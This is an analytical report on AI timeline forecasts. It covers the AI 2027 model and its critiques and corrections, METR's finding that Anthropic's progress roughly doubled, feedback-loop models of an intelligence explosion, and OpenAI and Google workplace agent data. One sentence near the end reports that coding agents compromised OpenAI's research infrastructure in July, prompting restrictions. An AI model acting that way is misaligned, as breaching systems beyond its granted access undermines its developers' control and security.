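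To choose r, Lifland estimated how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without first working out what the answers would imply. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks gave an r of about 0.93. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave about 0.7. On these estimates, the doubling time shrinks slowly at first and much faster once tasks take weeks or months. A nearly constant doubling time for tasks of up to 40 hours, like the one METR has measured since 2024, is therefore weak evidence against Lifland's view, and it doesn't support that view either.

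### A date that barely depends on the starting level

The formula T ÷ (1 − r) contains neither the starting horizon nor the required one. titotal made this a central objection. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

Fifteen nanoseconds is 36 doublings below 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings would delay the milestone by more than 13 years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they delay a 10-year horizon by only eight months. (The median in the Reddit test did move, to 2035, because about half of the simulations assumed a constant doubling time.)

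A shrinking doubling time also makes disagreements about the required horizon harder to see in the forecast dates. The horizons that Lifland and Jurkovic required differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. Their dates would be 28 months apart with a constant doubling time, but are less than eight months apart with the shrinking one, before any research speed-up.

Lifland replied that titotal's test shouldn't change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier because the AI has become more capable, the doubling time depends on the AI's current horizon rather than the date. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be much further back on the same curve, where a doubling takes about 16 years.

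That answers the nanosecond test, but the date then depends almost entirely on T and r. METR's data could narrow T, though Lifland's interval of 2.5 to 9 months still has the forecast reaching infinity anywhere from May 2027 to October 2032. No measurement supported the choice of r. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the time to infinity from 45 months to 90, yet the original simulation used exactly 0.9 in every superexponential run. Lifland added uncertainty about r in May 2025.

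titotal also fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data. They were almost indistinguishable up to 2025. By 2030, one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months.

Later data haven't settled whether the doubling time is shrinking. METR's 50% horizon doubled 5.3 times in the 21 months to November 2026, a pace almost midway between the constant and shrinking forecasts. That rise would have taken 24 months at a constant 4.5 months per doubling, and 19 months if the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one was 10% shorter than the last.

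### Errors in the code and on the chart

When titotal ran the model backwards, he found a mistake in the research speed-up. In the model, AI research in 2022 went at 0.6 times the speed it would have had without any help from AI.

The code interpolated the whole multiplier, so halfway to the superhuman coder the multiplier was √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 and never falls below 1 when extended back in time. Correcting the mistake delayed the median by nine months, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, paid titotal $500.

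The correction also made the superexponential curve fit METR's older models much better. The *Response* attributes much of this good fit to luck, because nobody had checked the curve against past data before publication.

titotal also noticed that the chart of time horizons in *AI 2027*, which the forecasters shared widely, did not come from the simulation. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%. The forecasters later found that it didn't show that either. The code had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm, so the curve rose too fast in 2025.

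### Later dates from new assumptions

Lifland's first revision, in May 2025, moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029. Better modelling of diminishing returns to research added 13 months. The other 5 months came from making superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, so that only a quarter of simulations started with it. The correction to the research speed-up then moved the median to November 2029. Together, these changes cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%, without any new evidence about AI.

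In December 2025, the group replaced the simulation with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. It predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. It ties each doubling of the horizon to growth in effective compute rather than to calendar time, so slower growth in computing power or hiring delays the doublings, and AI-assisted research speeds them up.

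The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The forecasters attribute the change mainly to better modeling of AI-assisted research, which now provides a smaller speedup before coding is fully automated, and less to new data. The date moved later even though they put more weight than before on superexponential growth, in which doubling times shrink, with a median r of 0.92.

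### Earlier dates in 2026

The table shows how the median dates for an Automated Coder then changed.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) came from data. The forecasters had previously assumed that METR's horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now put the figure at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5, because METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend and new models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for the milestone from three years to one, a change based on judgement rather than measurement, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

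The initial doubling time affects the forecast date more than the horizon threshold does. With an 80% horizon starting at about one hour, each doubling taking 92% as long as the one before (r = 0.92), and no research speed-up, cutting the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 brings a three-year horizon forward by 12 months. Lowering the threshold to one year brings the date forward by another two or three months.

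By August, the forecasters wanted to rely less on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed so strongly about superexponential growth that the same data could lead to vastly different dates. The forecasters added two other measures, coding uplift and revenue.

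Coding uplift is how many times faster a company's programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

time = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

That gives May 2028 if the doubling time is constant. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more kinds of coding tasks, but the forecasters think this matters much less for uplift than for the time horizon.

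However, the current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR cautioned that these figures were probably too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay Kokotajlo's date by a year, to May 2029.

The forecasters fitted an exponential curve to how the leading AI developer's revenue rose with its models' ECI scores. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They then had to guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

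All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be more confident. But the same person had chosen the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

### November 2026: back to 2027

The next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came less than three months later. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that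 AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They name METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, as the biggest single reason. From this they calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group. Either the model was badly off or METR's estimate is too high. They concluded that the model was off but could not find the error.

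They also tried several simpler ways of forecasting the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through AI's recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential through employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the rising research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
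| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The straight line in the first row assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, and it still gives 2027, so a forecast of that year no longer requires the doubling time to shrink. The forecast still depends on the recent pace being real. Several rows rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own reports, so the methods could all be wrong at once.

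### How the scenario has scored

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its writers to grade it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with how fast it moved in the scenario. A score of 100% means progress was on schedule, and 50% means it was half as fast. The overall score for 2025 was about 65%. A note added in July raised it to about 75% as more data came in, and in August Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a range of 70–90%.

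The overall score depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The results varied a lot:

- **SWE-bench Verified** was far behind. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- **OpenAI's revenue** was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion in October instead of June.
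- **The speed-up of AI research** was behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how large it was to begin with.
- **The 80% time horizon** grew at 104% of the predicted pace or 66% of it. The higher figure uses a typical run of the simulation that reaches the milestone on the scenario's schedule, and the lower one uses the faulty chart.

The last item shows that the same measurements can be on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which superexponential curve is the standard, so the score is weak evidence about the growth law. The forecasters also had to apply a single pace to the whole scenario, including the steep part in 2027 that nobody could grade yet. They calculated in April that a steady 65% pace would mean an Automated Coder in 2028, and in August that a 75% pace would mean mid-2027.

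Compared with other forecasts, 75% is a good result. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found most of them too low. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

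Todd's own forecasts from August 2025 were mixed. Todd expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Forecasters were much more accurate about the wider economy, where most correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP or employment by now.

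Even *AI 2027*, among the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison, underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd blames the low forecasts partly on the choice of trend. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters seem to have made the same mistake with METR's 80% horizon. It was 15 minutes in February 2025, and most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about six months. It reached three hours in April 2026, after doubling every 3.9 months. A forecaster could have avoided that error by assuming the faster exponential with a constant doubling time.

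## METR's assessment of Anthropic: a doubled pace or the start of compounding?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the AI Futures Project's biggest reason for moving its forecasts back to 2027. The doubled pace that METR found could mean a new exponential with half the old doubling time. It could also mean that each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, in which case the doubling time will keep shrinking.

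### What METR saw and what it could publish

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

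The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the pace had increased by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

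The result depends heavily on the method. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. With a total speedup of 1.9, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which matches the AI Futures Project's figure. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

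Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the matter. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

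Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup had been close to a factor of two for some time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

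The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

### A steeper line or one that keeps steepening

Even a single lasting change to a steeper line on the AECI requires AI's help to keep growing. Ord gives the equation that economists often use for research:

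dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, L is research labour and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ ÷ A^β, which stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β. A can keep growing twice as fast only if labour also grows at twice its former exponential rate.

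Suppose a company had to double its research staff every year just to keep progress steady. To sustain twice that pace, its research labour would have to quadruple every year. If it still only doubled its staff, AI would also have to double each researcher's output every year. A one-time increase in output would speed up progress only temporarily, because the company would use up the easier ideas sooner and progress would drift back to its old pace.

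The next table compares four possible paths from 1 November 2026. METR's new line rises about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. In the last row, the pace doubles with every 29 points gained, roughly as it did over the past year.

| Pace from November 2026 | Points gained by May 2027 | By November 2027 | By the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to 15 points a year | 8 | 15 | 18 |
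| Constant 29 points a year | 15 | 29 | 34 |
| Starts at 29 and doubles every year | 17 | 42 | 52 |
| Starts at 29 and doubles with every 29 points gained | 18 | 49 | 69 |

By May, a constant pace and the fastest compounding path differ by about 3 points. That gap would be hard to detect, because two of Epoch AI's published scores for Claude Fable 5.1 differ by 2 points. By November the gap is 20 points, more than a year of progress at the old pace. The fastest path reaches infinity around April 2028, while the one that doubles every year never does.

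### A jump at Mythos or a steeper slope?

The past year's scores might not reflect a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. In Anthropic's own fit, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, or about five months of progress, while Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it.

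Such a step can look like a steeper slope. If models come out at even intervals and a 5.8-point step occurs halfway through the year, a straight line fitted to that year is about 1.6 times as steep as the old trend, even though the pace is the same before and after the step.

The step could reflect a larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier above Opus, and suggests that progress may slow again as compute returns to trend. It also says Anthropic may optimise for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's.

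METR's chart includes unreleased models, and Mowshowitz argues that these rule out a one-time jump with no change of pace. Adding them raises the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. But two of them provide little independent evidence. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that they share dates with public models and are probably different versions of the same underlying models.

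dprkay, a reader on the forum LessWrong, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart under several assumptions. A line with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope matched the scores well, and its later part was 1.63 times as steep as the earlier trend. Starting the steeper section ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it, made the ratio 1.69. So the refit still supports a faster pace, but a smaller change than METR's 1.9.

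When dprkay left out the Mythos models, Opus scores rose even faster, at 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. The two trends can't both continue for long, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos, the larger model. dprkay thinks Opus may be catching up partly because Anthropic can now train it on Mythos's output, which would make part of its recent pace temporary.

METR's statement about training compute also counts against the larger-model explanation, though not conclusively. dprkay points out that Mythos could have been on the usual compute trend if Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. Comparing the models would then show a jump even though training compute had not grown any faster.

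dprkay's guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. One year of scores can't establish that the pace is still rising. Suppose ten models come out in a year and each lies about 1.5 points off the trend. By the formula used earlier for training compute, the standard error of the quadratic term is then about 6 points per year squared. A rise in pace from 22 to 30 points a year makes that term only 4.

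METR's time horizons don't show a doubled pace either. At about 5 ECI points per doubling, a gain of 15 points a year would have raised the horizon from 5 hours in November 2025 to 40 hours a year later, the figure the November update reported. A gain of 29 points would have raised it to about 280 hours. The comparison is rough, because the 40-hour horizon is for an OpenAI model, the AECI includes unreleased models, and AECI points may not convert into hours the way Epoch AI's do. Still, METR's assessment isn't a reason to halve the 3.6-month doubling time, because the measurements would already include any speed-up in the horizon since late 2025.

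### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Their work produces "compute multipliers", improvements in algorithms that have the same effect as more training compute. These account for only part of progress, and the rest comes from training compute itself. If f is the share that normally comes from compute multipliers and s is how many times faster researchers now find them, then

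overall pace = (1 − f) + f · s

For the pace to double, the speed-up s must be 3 if AI's share of it, f, is one half, or 2.5 if f is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both s and f are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, the standard economic formula for production with two inputs:

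s = √(labour uplift × compute uplift)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, its uplift is 1 and the labour uplift is s², or between 4 and 9. The faster pace has also used up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. A labour uplift of 10 means every researcher thinks, reads and works ten times as fast. Cotra considers this far more valuable than a team ten times as large, because a large team spends much of its effort on coordination.

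The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. The table gives the labour uplift before any adjustment for harder ideas.

| AI's effect on overall pace | Share from compute multipliers | Experiment compute | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | half | on its old trend | 9 |
| 2 times | two thirds | on its old trend | 6.3 |
| 1.7 times (80% of METR's AECI acceleration) | half | on its old trend | 5.8 |
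| 1.7 times | half | twice its old trend | 2.9 |
| 1.3 times (80% of the acceleration across all developers) | half | on its old trend | 2.7 |

Experiment compute may well have grown faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers extra experiment compute a likely driver of the acceleration. If so, AI labour accounts for less of the acceleration, and less of it is feedback from better models.

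Kwa (2026) had reached a lower figure in a July note, presenting the conclusions as a personal opinion that others at METR dispute. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, to calculate that doubling overall research speed requires a labour uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are close to Cotra's. The figures differ mostly because Kwa applies the formula to overall research speed, while Cotra applies it to compute multipliers, which must speed up by more than the total. With Kwa's exponents, a threefold speed-up in compute multipliers requires a labour uplift of 7.4.

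Kwa also estimated the uplift from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was 8 times as much as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI did not help with anything else, the uplift was √8, or 2.8, which by Greenblatt's formula makes research 1.77 times as fast. But AI-written code may be wordier or less useful. Dividing the code output by 1.83, a rough estimate of the extra wordiness, and allowing for AI helping less with the most important code reduces the uplift to about 2.

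Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 from their internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to 10. Self-reports are weak evidence, though. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes that partly to inexperience with AI, which is less of a problem at Anthropic.

Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. Researchers who already do a year's work in a month would build better AI sooner, and that AI would speed them up further. Cotra writes that "the naive extrapolation" of this process leads to superintelligence within a year.

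How soon that happens depends on how strongly each gain in ability speeds up the next. In the earlier table, the pace doubled with every 29 points, and the index reached infinity in April 2028. It would reach infinity in November 2027 if the pace doubled with every 20 points, or in November 2028 if it doubled with every 40. METR's published evidence doesn't determine how many points each doubling takes, so it can't confirm the date.

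### Whether the loop keeps gaining speed

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the automation of AI research and an intelligence explosion as separate questions. METR's assessment convinced Davidson that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but Davidson considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Such acceleration requires a feedback loop strong enough to sustain it even if compute stays fixed. In this loop, better AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort and so produces better AI.

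The evidence is strongest for the link from better AI to more labour. A moderate rise in ECI scores seems to have brought a large increase in useful research labour, and Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before. Davidson added in a revised version that the cause is unclear and could be better coding help, better research performance or something else.

The link from labour to total research effort is less certain. Davidson thinks the doubled pace rules out the view that scarce compute would cancel almost any gain in labour, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger training scales, so researchers might need more training compute to discover them.

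A formula from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows why a bottleneck could appear late. With fixed compute and equal weights on the two inputs, research effort relative to its starting level is

(½ + ½ · U^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where U is the labour uplift and σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, √U.

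| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can't make research more than twice as fast, so a 2.5-fold speed-up in compute multipliers would rule that value out, unless experiment compute had grown faster too. But σ values of 0.7 and 1 are both compatible with Cotra's range of 2 to 3, and give clearly different results only at much higher levels of automation. METR's finding of no obvious bottlenecks for the next year is some evidence against a low ceiling on the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

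Davidson changed his view least on the link from research effort to better AI. Part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, so each unit of effort achieved more than expected. If AI labour explains less of the acceleration, this link must explain more of it.

Ord's equation combines these links. If AI does all the research, labour is the number of AI workers that the available compute can run, which is C · A, where C is compute and A is efficiency. The equation then becomes

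dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With fixed compute, growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, the exponent on A is 1.2 and growth is hyperbolic. But if experiments need the fixed compute and it accounts for half of research effort, λ effectively falls to 0.4 and the exponent to 0.8, so growth is slower than exponential. Both cases could show the same doubled pace in 2026, while Anthropic's staff and compute are still growing.

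Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion may or may not happen, and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion. That could bring a 2027 or 2028 milestone forward considerably without the doubling time shrinking any further.

A forecast of superintelligence must also assume that a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings are about automating AI research, whereas many people with long timelines doubt this later step. They expect a shortage of data from fields outside AI research to hold it back. The AECI can't test that objection, because it measures performance on well-specified tasks.

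## Workplace data from OpenAI and Google: does the trend hold outside benchmarks?

Most measurements behind forecasts for 2027 and 2028 come from well-specified tasks. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on the tasks their own staff give to AI agents. Time horizons based on this data are minutes long, whereas benchmarks suggest hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading about current ability and future growth.

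If the time horizon is shorter at work than on METR's tasks but doubles as fast, each milestone arrives later by the same amount of time. If it also doubles more slowly, the delay grows with each doubling needed to reach the milestone.

### What the companies published

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) tracks how often coding agents succeeded at real requests from members of its research organisation. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

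A sequel from 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, updated the figures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

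Success also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not reflect ability alone.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, which the November figures exclude, so the claim is easier to reconcile with a 35% success rate on 4–8 hour tasks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

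Google published its workplace data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's separate safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and describes AI as automating some components while humans remain involved.

### A 33-fold gap

Naam compared the companies' 80% horizons with those implied by benchmarks, using ECI scores to estimate each model's horizon on METR's scale. The table shows how many times longer the benchmark-based horizons are.

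| Source of the longer horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |
| Best ECI score on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The best ECI score on 1 September implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

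If the workplace and benchmark horizons both double every 3.6 months, the 33-fold gap, which is 5.0 doublings, would put the workplace horizon 18 months behind. The 41-fold gap would be a delay of 19 months, and the 177-fold gap a delay of 27 months. The gaps would therefore be less damaging to an exponential forecast than the ratios make them sound.

### Why the level is lower

METR found similar exponential trends across fields, though at very different levels, and expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A 33-fold gap between tidy tasks and office work is therefore unsurprising. But METR's comparison doesn't show that the horizon for everyday work at an AI company doubles at the same rate.

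Part of the gap may come from whose working time is measured. METR bases task length on how long capable newcomers take, and on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, that difference alone could account for 2.3 to 4.2 of the 5 doublings.

METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. A program can pass every test and still lack documentation or be too awkward to maintain. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgement. These are closer to this kind of work, but they don't yet provide a doubling time.

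### Is the workplace horizon growing more slowly?

Naam also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The comparison with METR's trend is more informative. Falling behind *AI 2027* is weak evidence of a slowdown, because that curve's doubling time shrinks, so even a workplace horizon with a constant doubling time would fall further behind it.

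OpenAI's two length bands allow a rough check over a slightly longer period, because two success rates determine both the 50% horizon and the slope β of METR's success curve. Suppose typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 and 0.15. The odds halved when task length doubled, so β was 1 and the 50% horizon was 2.8 × 0.30 = 0.84 hours, or 51 minutes. In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, so the slope was flatter, at 0.66.

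| Calculation | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, shared slope | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, shared slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The 80% horizon barely grows when the slopes are separate, much as Naam reports, but both horizons double about as fast as METR's when they share one slope of 0.83. The same four success rates therefore support either a severe slowdown or no slowdown. METR's March analysis favoured a shared slope for METR's own tasks, but nobody has shown that a shared slope also fits OpenAI's tasks better.

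The 80% figures are especially fragile because they extend the curve from tasks that take several hours to ones that take a few minutes. If October's success rate on 4–8 hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the separate-slope method would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes and a doubling time of 4.7 months. A worse result on long tasks makes the 80% horizon longer because it steepens the curve.

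A change in the mix of tasks could easily move the success rate by that much. If a tenth of the tasks in a band switched from monitoring training runs to writing the code that runs finished models, the success rate would fall by about 5 percentage points at the rates OpenAI reported. OpenAI's September post shows that the mix does change, with large increases in technical help and monitoring since January. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

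Success rates understate the gain in ability if researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers are mainly learning which tasks to avoid. The period Naam uses was also unusual because OpenAI added restrictions to its training environment after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, then restricted the use of its Astra model in August. Either change could have affected the work researchers delegated.

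Four months is a very short time to measure a growth rate. Suppose OpenAI had five monthly readings, each about half a doubling off the trend. At an 80% success rate, an error of two percentage points in one band can move a reading that far. The formula used earlier for training compute would then give the pace a standard error of about 2.3 doublings a year. METR's 3.6-month doubling time equals 3.3 doublings a year, so the readings could not reliably distinguish that pace from no growth.

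This difference greatly affects a forecast. The next table shows when the 80% horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month, if it started in October 2026 at either the 12-minute workplace horizon or one 33 times longer.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 hours (benchmarks) | early 2028 | autumn 2028 | 2034 |
| 12 minutes (workplace) | autumn 2029 | late 2030 | 2042 |

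OpenAI's data are good evidence for the lower starting level, but we can't use them to choose a column. The date also depends on the required success rate. Starting from the 2.2-hour workplace horizon at 50% success, a month-long horizon would arrive in late summer 2028 at METR's pace, or in spring 2029 with a 5-month doubling time.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections to the argument: the ECI may be a poor measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the workplace tasks may be impossible.

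The ECI objection is partly valid for the largest ratios. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is usually a quarter or a fifth as long, so it should be around 8 to 10 hours, not 26.7. That estimate reduces the 133-fold gap to between 40- and 50-fold, which is still large and close to Naam's ratio for matching models.

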